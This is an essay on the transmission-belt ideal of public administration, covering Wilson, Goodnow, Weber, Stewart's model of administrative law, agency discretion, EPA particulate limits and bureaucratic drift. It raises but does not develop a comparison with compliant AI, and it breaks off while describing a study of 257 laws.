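# The transmission-belt ideal of public administration and whether compliant AI realizes it

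## Agencies, statutes and the idea of neutral administration

The transmission-belt ideal is a view about what makes the power of unelected officials legitimate. Voters elect lawmakers, and in some countries a president, who decide what the government will do. Officials carry out those decisions and add nothing of their own. Their authority comes only from the elected, and they have none to act on their own preferences. The image comes from factory machinery, in which a belt carries an engine's motion to the machine that does the work. The American legal scholar Richard Stewart brought it into administrative law in the 1970s, but the idea is older. People usually trace it to three writers active between the 1880s and the end of the First World War: Woodrow Wilson, Frank Goodnow and Max Weber. It bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system that carried out every instruction without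 resistance, and had no aims of its own, would look like the perfect official. Whether it would be one depends on what officials do between receiving a statute and deciding a case.

### One decision and the authority behind it

Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back and applies for a disability benefit. A government examiner reads her medical file, concludes that she could still do a desk job, and refuses the claim. What entitles this unelected examiner to decide whether she gets the money?

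The usual answer traces the examiner's authority back to the voters. The examiner works for an agency, a government body that administers statutes, and the agency told him how to assess claims. It had the power to do so because the legislature passed a statute that created the benefit and put the agency in charge of it. Lawyers call such a grant of authority, to make rules or to decide cases, a delegation. The worker can therefore at least trace the refusal to lawmakers whom she and her fellow citizens elected. An administrator's elected principal is the legislature or elected executive on whose behalf the administrator acts. The examiner's elected principal here is the legislature.

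Authority passes down this chain, and each level should be accountable to the one above it. If refusals like this one anger enough people, they can vote for different lawmakers, who can amend the statute. The agency must then change its instructions, and the examiner must decide the next case differently.

Agencies use delegated power in two main ways. In rulemaking, an agency issues general rules, which might provide, for instance, that a person who can sit for six hours a day counts as able to do desk work. In adjudication, an official applies the rules to one person, as the examiner did. In American federal law, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set standard procedures for both. Mashaw (2010), in *The American Model of Federal Administrative Law*, describes the system that grew from it. An agency gives public notice of a proposed rule and takes comments. Officers independent of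 the agency's prosecuting side can preside over formal hearings. Courts presume that they may review agency actions, and they examine procedure and reasoning closely while deferring more on the substance of policy. In the 1970s judges also extended the constitutional guarantee of due process to decisions about benefits, so the injured worker has a right to fair procedure as well as to whatever the statute provides.

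None of this removes discretion, the range of decisions an administrator may lawfully choose among. Suppose the statute covers anyone whose injury "prevents work". If the lawmakers did not say whether that means this woman's old job, any job at all, or any job within reach of her home, the agency has to decide. Voters elected the lawmakers who wrote the statute, but someone at the agency who never faced an election picked six hours rather than four. And when two doctors disagree about how long she can sit, the examiner picks which of them to believe. A court might well have upheld a different choice at each of these points.

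Mashaw calls the belief that early statutes left administrators little discretion a myth. Many early statutes were very specific, as many are now, but others were as loose as any written since. When the first Congress continued the pensions of disabled soldiers in 1789, the statute provided for payment under such regulations as the President might direct, and contained little else. A statute of 1804 told officials to settle private claims to public land "according to justice and equity". During the trade embargo of 1807 to 1809, naval officers and customs collectors could seize a ship if, in their opinion, its owner meant to evade the embargo. A wounded veteran in 1789 was therefore in about the same position as the warehouse worker, except that the rules for his pension came from the President, who was himself an elected principal.

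### Wilson and the knife

For much of the nineteenth century, the United States tied officials to elected leaders through the spoils system, which dates from Andrew Jackson's presidency. The winning party gave government jobs to its own supporters, which led to a great deal of corruption and bad work. In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, then a young academic, supported the movement to end this system.

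American government was taking on new work, such as regulating railroads, and the best methods for doing it came from autocratic governments in Prussia and Napoleon's France. Wilson had to explain how a democracy could borrow these methods without becoming autocratic. He argued that if he saw a murderous fellow sharpening a knife cleverly, he could copy the man's technique without copying his intention to commit murder. In the same way, an American could learn from a monarchist who ran a good office and go on serving the people.

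The comparison with sharpening a knife works only if some part of government is a technique that serves any purpose equally well. Wilson thought administration was that part. "Administrative questions are not political questions", he wrote. In his view, politicians should set the tasks of administrative offices but not interfere in how the offices are run. He took the distinction from the Swiss-born jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli, who assigned great and universal matters to politics and individual and small ones to administration. On this distinction, a general law imposing a tax stands above administration, while working out what one citizen owes under it is administration, as are delivering the mail and hanging a criminal.

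Wilson explicitly denied that the administrator is or ought to be "a mere passive instrument", so his view only partly matches the transmission-belt ideal. He thought administrators have, and should have, a will of their own in choosing the means. He distinguished general plans from the special means of carrying them out, and he left administrators a good deal of thinking to do about the means.

Wilson cared about popular control, but he also wanted administrators to have a lot of power. He argued that the public can hold officials responsible only if it can tell who deserves the praise or blame. That is clear when the head of a service holds the power, but not when it is scattered among many people who can hide behind one another. If the head must also achieve open success to keep the job, wide freedom to act will sober him, whereas an official with little power feels safely unnoticed and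 grows careless. Wilson therefore called "large powers and unhampered discretion" indispensable conditions of responsibility. He gave the public the role of "authoritative critic", like a householder who need not cook dinner herself but has to trust the cook with the fires and ovens.

This argument has force when applied to heads of departments but is much weaker for the examiner. His refusals are small and numerous, no newspaper follows them, and he can be careless or harsh for years without any visible success or failure. Wilson expected ordinary officials to give "steady, hearty allegiance" to the policy of the government they served, which would be set by statesmen answerable to public opinion, but an examiner can be loyal to that policy and still not know which doctor to believe. It is also unclear whether the agency's six-hour rule is a "means" in Wilson's sense, since making it stricter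 or looser changes who gets paid and so changes the goal itself.

Scholars have argued for decades about how sharply Wilson meant to divide politics from administration. Revisionists such as Paul Van Riper and James Svara deny that he endorsed a real dichotomy. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, thinks they go too far, and his reading seems better. On that reading, Wilson did want the two kept apart in practice, but he treated the difference as one of degree, distinguished kinds of work rather than sets of offices, and left officials much discretion. Overeem also finds a tension in the whole reform movement. Reformers, including Wilson, wanted administration to be businesslike, which required separating it from politics, but also responsible, which required subordinating it to politics. Wilson later softened the distinction further, telling students in the 1890s that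 administration is indirectly a constant source of public law. He also influenced the early discipline less than his fame suggests, since scholars hardly mentioned his essay before 1926 and seldom commented on it until the 1950s.

### Goodnow's two functions

Frank Goodnow, who taught administrative law at Columbia and became the first president of the American Political Science Association, made the idea more systematic. In *Politics and Administration*, Goodnow (1900) reduced Montesquieu's legislative, executive and judicial powers to two functions. He reasoned that a state, like a person, must form a will before acting on it. Politics is the expression of the state's will, and administration is its execution, which includes the courts' application of the law to particular cases.

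Goodnow argued that popular government requires the execution of the state's will to be subordinate to its expression, because a body that expresses the will can more easily represent the people. This is the basic idea of the transmission belt. But he acknowledged that the two functions, though distinct, are not divided between separate organs of government. The organ that mainly executes the state's will usually also expresses that will "in its details", subject to the general principles that the legislature has laid down. In the disability case, this means that the agency does politics when it writes the six-hour rule, even though everyone calls it an administrative body and its delegation is lawful.

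Goodnow also looked at what happens when lawmakers try to leave officers no choices. The American states had inherited from England a system in which local officers answered to the statute and the courts, with no administrative superior. A legislature that disliked their work could only write their duties in more detail and hope that judges would enforce them. Goodnow thought that no government could run strictly on these principles, because no legislature could exercise the control they demanded and responsibility was too diffuse. The making and execution of law still had to be coordinated, and political parties did this from outside the legal structure by choosing both the lawmakers and the officers. The party in control could then use the offices to thwart the popular will. If he was right, the attempt to apply the people's will to every detail of government helped create the party machines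 that thwarted it. But Goodnow was arguing for centralized administration, and parties had many other reasons to want control of government jobs, so his history is better evidence that detailed statutes failed to secure faithful execution than that they created the party machines.

Goodnow's remedy, according to Overeem, was to leave only purely executive work under direct political supervision. Semi-judicial work, such as that of inspectors and election officers, should be independent of politics, and so should most of what we would now call management. The examiner who weighs two medical reports would probably belong with the inspectors. If so, Goodnow would want him shielded from the politicians whose will he executes, because a benefit should not depend on how the applicant votes.

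### Weber's official

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the ideal its model official, who obeys even when he disagrees. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber contrasted the honor of the political leader with that of the official. A leader takes a stand, fights for it, and bears a personal responsibility that he cannot pass to anyone else. An official administers without scorn or bias. He objects to an order that seems wrong to him, but if his superior insists, he carries it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought the whole administrative apparatus would collapse without this self-denial.

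Weber saw a danger in *Beamtenherrschaft*, or rule by officials. He disagreed with German admirers of the bureaucracy, who regarded it as a disinterested body above the parties that served the general interest. He did not believe in a general interest of that sort. According to Overeem, he thought that officials either do what their political superiors want or serve interests of their own, and that in Prussia those interests were largely the landed nobility's. On this view, an official who acts on his own idea of the public good is a politician whom nobody can hold responsible. If he obeys instead, responsibility rests with a political superior who has publicly accepted it.

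Weber expected this official to make independent decisions and show initiative, on larger issues as well as in single cases. In a work of 1918 that Overeem quotes, he mocked the notion that officials do only routine work while the leader does the interesting part. He also saw that any question, however technical, can become political. He distinguished officials from politicians by the kind of responsibility they bear, much more than by the subjects they deal with. Even the act of obedience that Weber praised most requires judgment and convictions, since the official must notice that an order looks wrong, say why, and then obey despite the objection.

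Weber's official is not inherently democratic either. Overeem warns against reading Weber as a committed defender of liberal democracy, since Weber valued elections largely because they gave strong leaders room to act. The discipline he describes would serve an emperor as readily as a parliament, just as anyone could use Wilson's sharpened knife. Faithful execution passes on whatever legitimacy exists at the top of the chain, but it cannot make up for a lack of it.

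### What the ideal claims

People who speak of neutral administration often conflate three claims. The first is that politics and administration can be separated, so that we can tell which of the two a given question belongs to. The second is that they should be separated, with politicians staying out of administrative work and officials staying out of politics. The third is that administration needs no judgment, because elected politicians have already decided everything. A defender of the spoils system might accept the first claim but reject the second, and welcome party control of every office. Someone else could accept the second but reject the third, wanting politicians kept away from benefit examiners because the examiners need to exercise judgment and partisans would corrupt it.

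Wilson held that politics and administration can be separated, at least roughly, and should be, but he also held that administration requires judgment. Goodnow distinguished the two functions and admitted that government bodies mix them, but he still wanted a protected sphere for administration. Weber focused on the duties of politicians and officials, and he was as firm as Wilson that officials must think. Calling the administrator a cog is therefore a poor summary of all three views.

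The transmission-belt ideal allows officials to use judgment to find an answer that the statute and the facts already fix. An examiner may, for example, need years of training to read a spinal scan. The ideal does not allow officials to follow their own preferences when several answers fit the statute equally well. It therefore assumes that officials rarely need to make such choices, and its plausibility depends largely on how much of administration consists of finding answers rather than choosing among them.

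The ideal can be set out as an argument in which premise 1 states what makes a decision legitimate and premises 2 to 5 state what must be true for administrators to meet that standard. If any of these four is false, administration is illegitimate by the standard in premise 1. None of the three writers accepted the whole argument. All three left officials choices that no instruction settles, which contradicts premise 4, and Weber also regarded the popular will in premise 2 as a fiction.

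1. A decision by government is legitimate if, and only if, it carries out a choice that the public has made through the people it elected. An official's expertise or good intentions are no substitute.
2. The public has a will, and elections and legislative votes turn it into instructions.
3. The instructions reach the administrator from a single elected principal, or from several who agree.
4. The instructions, together with the facts, settle what the administrator should do in each case.
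5. An administrator can do what the instructions require without adding preferences of his own.
6. Therefore administrators can act legitimately, and they do so exactly when they pass on the will of their elected principals and add no choices of their own.

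## Stewart's transmission-belt model and how it broke down

In "The Reformation of American Administrative Law" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1975), Richard Stewart used the image of a transmission belt to describe what he called the traditional model of administrative law. This was a set of doctrines that American courts and legislatures had developed since the late nineteenth century to control railroad commissions and later agencies. The legal scholar Lisa Schultz Bressman quotes his definition in *Beyond Accountability*: the model "conceives of the agency as a mere transmission belt for implementing legislative directives". Stewart did not think agencies worked this way in 1975. He wanted to explain why the law had treated them as if they did, and what judges were replacing the model with.

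### The four requirements

Before the traditional model, people wronged by an official usually sued him for damages. Stewart (2003), in *Administrative Law in the Twenty-First Century*, gives the example of a Massachusetts case from 1891. Public health officials had killed a horse they reasonably but wrongly believed was diseased, and the owner sued them much as he might have sued a neighbor who shot it. The officials relied on a statute about abating nuisances, but Justice Holmes read it as allowing them to kill only horses that really were diseased, so it gave them no defense.

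A lawsuit of this kind works well enough for a dead horse but is awkward for a railroad rate. Suppose a commission orders a railroad to carry grain for eight cents a bushel instead of ten. Nobody has trespassed on anything, and a jury is badly placed to say what carrying grain should cost. For such cases the traditional model had four requirements:

1. An agency may impose a burden on a private person only if the legislature has authorized it, through rules that control what the agency does.
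2. The agency must use procedures that tend to keep its decisions within those rules.
3. The agency must decide in a way that allows a court to check the decision afterwards.
4. A court must be available to check it.

In the grain case, the commissioners must first find a statute that lets them act, such as one that forbids unreasonable rates. They must then hold a hearing, much like a trial, where the railroad can prove its costs and dispute the shippers' claims. The hearing makes it harder for them to decide on grounds unrelated to the statute, such as a grudge against the railroad. They must base their findings on the record of the hearing. If the railroad goes to court, the judges check whether the evidence in the record supports the findings and whether the statute permits the order.

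The requirements depend on one another. Judges cannot tell whether the commissioners followed the statute if there is no record, and commissioners who never face a court could hold a hearing and then ignore it. When all four requirements are met, a court that upholds the order can tell the railroad that the elected legislature authorized its loss.

The court, however, has found only that the legislature permitted an eight-cent rate. If the statute permitted no other rate, it would follow that the legislature chose this one, but nine cents may also be reasonable. The claim that the agency merely transmits the legislature's choices therefore depends on a strong form of the first requirement, in which the statute determines the agency's choice rather than just limiting it.

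### A model for protecting liberty

Stewart traced the first requirement to the social contract theories of Hobbes and Locke, which hold that only consent can justify government coercion. Citizens have consented to be coerced by their legislature but not by a commission, so a commission may coerce them only as far as the legislature has authorized. He also thought statutory limits stop officials from using government power to indulge their own prejudices.

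Bressman concludes that the early model was meant to prevent arbitrary treatment of individuals, and that scholars became preoccupied with accountability to majorities only later. Stewart's 2003 essay fits this less neatly than his 1975 article, because he writes there that the new commissions caused a "democratic anxiety", which the model relieved by tying each imposition on a private person to an elected legislature. Both concerns were probably present from the start, but judging by who could use the model's protections, liberty clearly came first. A railroad could challenge a commission's order in court, while a shipper who thought the commission too timid generally had no such recourse. According to Stewart, the traditional model restrained regulation.

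The political scientist Martin Shapiro relates this preference to an older difference between legal traditions. In continental Europe, administrative law belonged to public law, and judges had to give special recognition to the state's claims in conflicts with individuals. Nineteenth-century liberals in Britain and America rejected the whole idea.

The traditional model would have done little for the injured warehouse worker. If inspectors fine her employer over the shelving that hurt her, the employer can demand a statute authorizing the fine, a hearing and review by a court. But if the inspectors never visit the warehouse, she has no comparable way to make them come. When the examiner refuses her disability claim, he coerces nobody and takes nothing she already owned, so a theory about consent to coercion hardly applies to his decision.

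The model was therefore never a full version of the transmission-belt ideal. It could stop an agency from doing what the legislature had not authorized, but could do little to make the agency carry out what the legislature wanted. An agency that did nothing would have satisfied all four requirements without carrying out any of the legislature's wishes.

### Statutes with nothing definite to transmit

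Bressman dates the model's failure from about 1930. To revive the economy during the Depression, Congress created agencies with broad powers and gave them little guidance on how to use them. Courts could still keep these agencies within their statutes, but Stewart notes that the statutory limits were so wide that the agencies had vast discretion. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act for delegating too much, but Stewart wrote in 2003 that it had not struck down a statute on that ground since. In his 1975 article, he wrote that private persons are exposed to "the unruled will of executive officials" where statutes do not effectively dictate what an agency does.

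Statutes kept getting looser after the Depression. James Landis, a leading New Deal administrator, had defended wide agency powers in a 1938 book. He was more critical in the *Landis report* (1960), which he wrote for President-elect Kennedy. He found that Congress rarely took back a delegation and increasingly relaxed the standards that came with it. Agencies often had little to guide them beyond "their conception of the public interest".

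Suppose the statute in the grain case now directs the commission only to set rates "in the public interest." The commission can still hold its hearing, compile its record and defend itself in court, but the judges have almost nothing to compare the order with. Rates of eight, nine and ten cents all comply with the statute, and even a long hearing record may not show which one Congress wanted. Three of the model's four requirements are still met, but they no longer connect the commission's decision to a choice that Congress made.

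Defenders of the New Deal answered that expertise would constrain agencies where statutes did not. As Stewart explained their reasoning, if the goal is given, the right policy depends only on the facts, and someone subject to an expert agency is no more at the mercy of its will than a patient is at the mercy of a skilled doctor. Many lawyers still objected that agencies decided matters without hearings and acted as prosecutor and judge in the same case. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 was, in Stewart's words, "an uneasy accommodation" between the traditional model and Landis's vision of management by experts.

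In the following decades the courts tried to repair the traditional model. They looked harder at the evidence behind agency findings and made agencies explain their decisions, including any departure from past practice. They sometimes read vague statutes narrowly. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the State Department the power to refuse passports to people it suspected of Communist ties. Stewart thought these changes were still meant to protect private autonomy. But a judge who reads a limit into a vague statute may be supplying an instruction that no lawmaker gave, and so making the choice that the agency would otherwise have made.

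Stewart wrote that by the 1970s people doubted not only the experts' competence but also "the very existence of an ascertainable 'national welfare'" for them to pursue. He attributed this doubt to the difficulty of managing a modern economy and to the influence of welfare economics and of political scientists who saw policy as a bargain among groups. The doubt is a much worse problem for the comparison with medicine than an occasional bad doctor, because a patient and her doctor usually agree about what health is. If shippers and railroads disagree about what a good rate would achieve, the expert has to choose the goal as well as the means.

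### The charge of capture

In the late 1960s the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his followers accused agencies of serving the industries they were supposed to regulate. People called such agencies "captured". In 1970 Nader's study groups published books attacking the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. Stewart lists the wide acceptance of this critique among the main causes of the change in administrative law.

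American Heritage reports that critics on the left accused regulators of surrendering to powerful business groups, while those on the right accused them of taking over the work of business managers without answering for the results. The idea of capture has also remained imprecise. Philip Wallach calls it "rather undisciplined" in *What Is Regulatory Capture*, a review of a 2014 book that tries to make the idea more rigorous.

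The charge that a commission favors railroads implies that it should have set some other rate. If neither the statute nor any ascertainable public interest fixes the rate, it is hard to say what the commission has departed from. Critics could still object to how the commission decided. A railroad sends lawyers and economists to every hearing, while the farmers and grocers who end up paying its rates mostly stay at home. An agency that hears one side year after year will probably come to see things as that side does, even if nobody bribes or threatens it. This version of the charge requires no view about the correct rate, and it suggests a remedy that courts could provide, which is to let the other side participate.

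Critics also complained that agencies failed to act at all. Cutler (1974), in *Improving Agency Capacity for Handling Environmental Issues*, observed that the Environmental Protection Agency might respond on its own to the Clean Air Act's specific directives, but had taken up several harder problems, including transportation controls and the protection of air that was still clean, only after courts ordered it to. This is one lawyer's assessment of one agency, but it fits the idea that agencies carry out definite instructions much better than indefinite ones. It also shows why people who wanted more regulation went to court, where the traditional model had given them no role.

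### The courts turn to interest representation

Stewart called the next stage the interest representation model. Judges gave more people the right to challenge an agency and to take part in its proceedings, and they required the agency to consider the interests of everyone affected.

Under the traditional model, standing, the right to bring a case, belonged mainly to the regulated firm. In 1970 the Supreme Court adopted a broader test, which let data-processing companies challenge a ruling that allowed banks to compete with them, even though the ruling required nothing of them. Courts also let environmental and consumer groups sue. The Supreme Court had already allowed firms to challenge a rule before an agency enforced it, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) was among the decisions that extended due process to government benefits.

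Wider access would have meant little if agencies could ignore what participants said. The Administrative Procedure Act allowed courts to set aside decisions that were "arbitrary" or "capricious", a standard that seemed to require only minimal rationality. In the 1970s, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington made it far more demanding by requiring agencies to set out the facts and reasoning behind a rule, consider the relevant alternatives, and answer significant comments from participants. Lawyers call this hard-look review. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped lower courts from imposing extra hearing procedures of their own, but in 1983 it endorsed a version of hard-look review when it held that a federal agency had not adequately explained its withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts.

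Suppose an agency proposes a limit of fifty pounds on what warehouse workers may lift. A union submits a study of back injuries at forty pounds, and a trade association submits estimates of what a lower limit would cost. If the agency ignores the study, the union can ask a court to send the rule back. The court will ask whether the agency addressed the study and explained its choice. It will not compare the limit with what Congress intended, because Congress had no particular weight in mind.

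Stewart called the new arrangement a "surrogate political process". On this view, an agency's decision is legitimate because the affected interests had a say in making it, which is the same sort of reason that a statute is legitimate. The agency now acts like a small legislature, whereas under the transmission-belt model its legitimacy came from carrying out the legislature's instructions. By the standard of the transmission-belt ideal, this is no improvement, because voters did not choose the union, the trade association or the officials who weigh one against the other.

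Scholars disagree about why the change happened. Bressman connects it with the constitutional theorist Alexander Bickel, who argued in 1962 that courts are suspect in a democracy because they can overrule the majority's representatives. She thinks this concern with majorities spread to agencies. The timing fits, but she concedes that almost no one writing about agencies' legitimacy cited Bickel. The idea of representing interests inside agencies was also much older. Leiserson published *Interest Representation in Administrative Regulation* in 1942.

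Stewart's emphasis on judges has critics too. Rodriguez and Weingast (2015) argue that the usual account, in which federal judges rescue the administrative state, omits a central part of the transformation. Stewart's 2003 essay gives this some support by describing Congress's substantial role. Congress often instructed agencies to make general rules instead of deciding case by case, and it wrote citizen-suit provisions into new statutes. If lawmakers chose to have outside groups police the agencies, interest representation was partly an instruction from the elected principal, even though the resulting decisions were not.

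### Stewart's doubts

In his 1975 article, Stewart considered two explanations of the shift to interest representation, and neither made it a new foundation for administrative law. First, people might have permanently lost faith in the possibility of authoritative rules for making collective choices. In that case, interest representation was a technique for particular problems, and judges should use it only where the value of fully and formally assessing everyone's interests clearly outweighed the delay and expense. Second, the shift might be a passing phase, and a new theory might be forming "among the ruins of the old", though Stewart found it difficult to see what that theory would be.

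His worry about expense was reasonable. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, wrote in *Public Participation in Administrative Hearings* (1971) that a group that wants to influence a decision needs factual investigations, exhibits and expert witnesses as well as legal arguments, and that all of this is "enormously expensive". Rights of participation are therefore worth most to those who can afford to use them. Stewart's 2003 essay cites Richard Revesz's point that extra resources allow concentrated industries to take part in more proceedings than scattered consumers and environmentalists can, so a reform meant to counter industry's influence may sometimes increase it. Twenty-five years after the courts began to demand fuller explanations, Shapiro complained in *A Golden Anniversary* (1996) that rulemaking had become "painfully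 cumbersome, costly, and slow".

Stewart (1983), in *The Limits of Administrative Law*, proposed moving much of the responsibility for enforcing administrative law from courts to other authorities, though he thought no one would seriously want to exclude courts altogether. By 2003 he was also asking whom the participants represent. They appoint themselves, and the people they speak for may be unable to hold them to account. Arkush (2013), in *Direct Republicanism in the Administrative Process*, develops this objection. Courts bring in groups to speak for the public because officials might not act in its interest, but the groups might not either. He would let large panels of randomly selected citizens decide some policy questions, which would avoid self-appointed representatives but also abandon the idea that authority has to come through elections.

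The transmission-belt ideal requires an agency's decisions to be the public's decisions, and these objections show that better information does not make them so. The objections do not show that the courts were wrong to let more people take part, because an agency that has to answer the union's study will make some mistakes less often, whether or not the union truly speaks for warehouse workers.

### A working practice or a legal fiction

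Mashaw's history of federal administration from 1787 to 1887 contains no period when agencies simply transmitted the choices of lawmakers, though Stewart's account may suggest that they did so until Congress began to write vague statutes. Mashaw found that the statutes on pensions, land claims and the embargo were loose, and that departments often drafted the laws they would administer. The head of the General Land Office wrote the bill that reorganized it in 1836, and a secretary of the navy did the same for his department a few years later. Congress had virtually no staff of its own, and its members spent much of their time on private bills and individual cases. A department could therefore faithfully follow a law it had drafted while transmitting little of what lawmakers themselves had chosen.

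The courts of that century did not do what the traditional model needed either, and judicial review of the modern kind scarcely existed. Judges refused to compel or block an official's action wherever the statute left him any discretion. If someone sued an official for damages, the court decided the whole question afresh, and the official could lose everything he owned over an honest mistake. During the embargo, Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin warned Jefferson that customs collectors would not generally "risk all they are worth in doubtful cases". Massachusetts juries refused to convict people who broke the embargo. This sort of control could keep officials within a statute, but it could just as easily prevent the statute from taking effect.

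Agencies made their decisions consistent mostly through law they developed themselves. After the Civil War, the Bureau of Pensions decided hundreds of thousands of veterans' disability claims. Bureaus like it issued manuals on evidence and appeals, and several published their decisions as precedents. In 1881 the Land Office set up a board to review legal questions. These practices often made decisions fairer, but officials had devised them largely without instructions from Congress.

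The libertarian Cato Institute has published a different account, in which early American commissions could investigate but not bind private persons, and any order or fine had to go through a court. This may be true of the temporary fact-finding commissions it describes, but it is much less convincing for federal administration as a whole. The land commissions decided thousands of private claims, and the Post Office could exclude a firm's letters from the mail, which might destroy the business.

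Mashaw's evidence rules out the supposed golden age before the traditional model. It does not refute Stewart directly, because the period Mashaw studied ends in 1887, about when that model begins. The decades that followed were not a golden age either. From the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 onward, lawmakers commonly gave agencies broad discretion, over the objections of the legal scholar Ernst Freund, who wanted fixed and definite rules. Elizabeth Fisher and Sidney Shapiro discuss Stewart's narrative in a part of *Administrative Competence* (2020) headed "Confronting the Origin Myths of Administrative Law".

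Judges applied the model when they compared railroad orders with statutes and hearing records, and an agency that exceeded its powers could lose. But as a description of what agencies did, the model was closer to a legal fiction, a claim that courts treat as true so that they can decide a case. Once a judge found that the statute permitted an order, he treated the order as the legislature's own choice, although the legislature might have been equally content with several others.

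The fiction lasted because judges found it useful. In the late 1950s, after agencies had worked under very broad statutes for decades, Judge E. Barrett Prettyman declared that an agency's function was the administration of law, "no more, no less". Benjamin's *A Lawyer's View of Administrative Procedure* quotes him alongside Justice Felix Frankfurter, who called this emphasis "essential". A judge who accepts this view can uphold an agency's order without deciding whether it is good policy or admitting that unelected officials made the policy. Courts still work roughly this way when an agency imposes a penalty or revokes a license after a trial-type hearing, and Stewart expected them to continue.

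## How much choice statutes leave to administrators

The courts' legal fiction was closer to the truth for some statutes than for others, because some require an official only to determine a fact, while others leave most of the decision to the official.

The tariff law in *Field v. Clark* (1892) left the president very little choice. Congress had exempted sugar, coffee and a few other imported goods from duty. If the president found that a country exporting these goods charged unfair duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties listed in the statute would then apply. The Supreme Court upheld the law. The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe such statutes as giving the executive a "policymaking algorithm" in which tariff T applies if the president finds fact F.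 They connect the idea with Stewart's transmission belt, since the official contributes only the finding.

Even this law required the president to do more than find a fact. He had to decide whether the foreign duties were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and two conscientious presidents could disagree about that. Once he had decided, though, he had no say over the tariff. A commission that must act "in the public interest" has to choose both which facts matter and what to do about them.

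### Turning "public health" into a number

The Clean Air Act falls between these two. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants. Under wording that dates from 1970, the limits must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", in the "judgment" of the Administrator who heads the agency. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, described how the EPA had turned this wording into a limit for fine particles. These are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The EPA states the limit in micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over a year.

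Choosing the number is hard because nobody has found a safe level. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted that fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, and held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. The Administrator therefore may not use the usual reason for tolerating some pollution, which is that further cuts aren't worth the expense. The statute does not require him to eliminate all risk either, so he has to find some other reason to stop.

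In 2020 the Administrator appointed by President Trump kept the limit at 12. His scientific advisers, a committee of independent experts, could not agree on whether it should be lower. He looked at the average concentration reported across the studies linking fine particles to illness and death. That average was 13.5, and the limit was already below it.

In 2024 President Biden's Administrator lowered the limit to 9. By then the advisers all agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. The Administrator wanted a limit below the lowest long-term average concentration in any of the key American studies, which was 9.3.

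New science explains part of the change. The study that reported 9.3 came out after the previous review's cutoff date for research, and an adviser who had supported 12 later changed position. But the two Administrators also used different methods. Even on the same evidence, a limit set below the average of the studies will usually be higher than one set below the lowest of them. The choice between these methods depends on how cautious the government should be, which the phrase "an adequate margin of safety" does not settle.

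Industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. The agency had written that a limit of about 10.7 to 11 would generally keep people's exposure below the levels where the evidence of harm was strongest. The Administrator answered that he also wanted to protect people living where the air was dirtiest. The D.C. Circuit (2026) accepted this answer and upheld the limit of 9, but added that 9 was not necessarily "the only permissible judgment on this record".

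In November 2025, before that ruling, a new Administrator appointed by President Trump had asked the court to strike down the agency's own rule, partly because the rule ignored costs. The court refused. Control of the EPA had changed hands twice in five years, and the agency's position on fine particles had changed each time, although Congress had not changed the statutory wording the agency was applying.

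The limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November 2026, according to Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026). In August, business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026).

### How an agency can drift

An agency with this much discretion might use it to pursue a policy that the lawmakers did not want. A small model shows why lawmakers often cannot overrule the agency.

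Suppose every possible policy falls on a scale from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives wants 30, the Senate wants 50 and the president wants 70. They compromise on a statute meant to produce 50, but the agency prefers 65 and adopts it. To overrule the agency, the House and Senate must pass a new statute and the president must sign it. Both chambers would vote to return the policy to 50, but the president would veto the bill because he prefers 65 to anything lower. He would like to raise it to 70, but neither chamber would agree. The agency's policy stands because no change from 65 suits all three.

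Political scientists call the 15-point gap bureaucratic drift, the difference between the policy the enacting lawmakers intended and the policy the agency adopts. In this example the agency can safely choose anything from 30 to 70. If it wanted 90, it would have to settle for 70, because all three would gain from lowering anything higher. The model assumes that the two chambers lack the votes to override a veto and that no court intervenes. It also treats the compromise of 50 as a single shared intention, which real legislatures may not have.

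The model undermines one common defense of delegation, which is that Congress must approve of what agencies do because it rarely reverses them. In the example, the House and the Senate both dislike the agency's policy but do nothing. Voters who dislike the policy can also find it hard to change, because they may have to replace a president as well as their legislators.

Congress can protect itself by limiting the agency in advance. If the statute forbids the agency to go more than 5 points from 50, the agency will choose 55. If it tries 65, a court can stop it without anyone having to assemble a majority. Epstein and O'Halloran's example of such a range is a law that lets officials set crop price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark for fair farm prices. Congress could also leave no range. It could have fixed the permitted level of benzene in the air at one part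 per million in the workplace safety act of 1970, and the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to enforce that.

But lawmakers may pick a bad number. They delegate partly because the agency knows more than they do, and tighter limits let them use less of its knowledge.

Congress also has looser controls. It can require hearings and reports, or it can rely on what Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called "fire alarms", waiting for the groups that an agency's decisions affect to complain instead of patrolling the agency constantly. It is hard to tell how well this works. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that if Congress never punishes an agency, it may have lost interest, or the agency may be so afraid of punishment that it never steps out of line, and the two cases look much the same to an observer.

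### Measuring discretion across 257 laws

Epstein and O'Halloran tried to measure how much discretion Congress grants administrators. They began with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990. They added the important laws of 1991 and 1992, then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without an adequate summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress. This left 257 laws.

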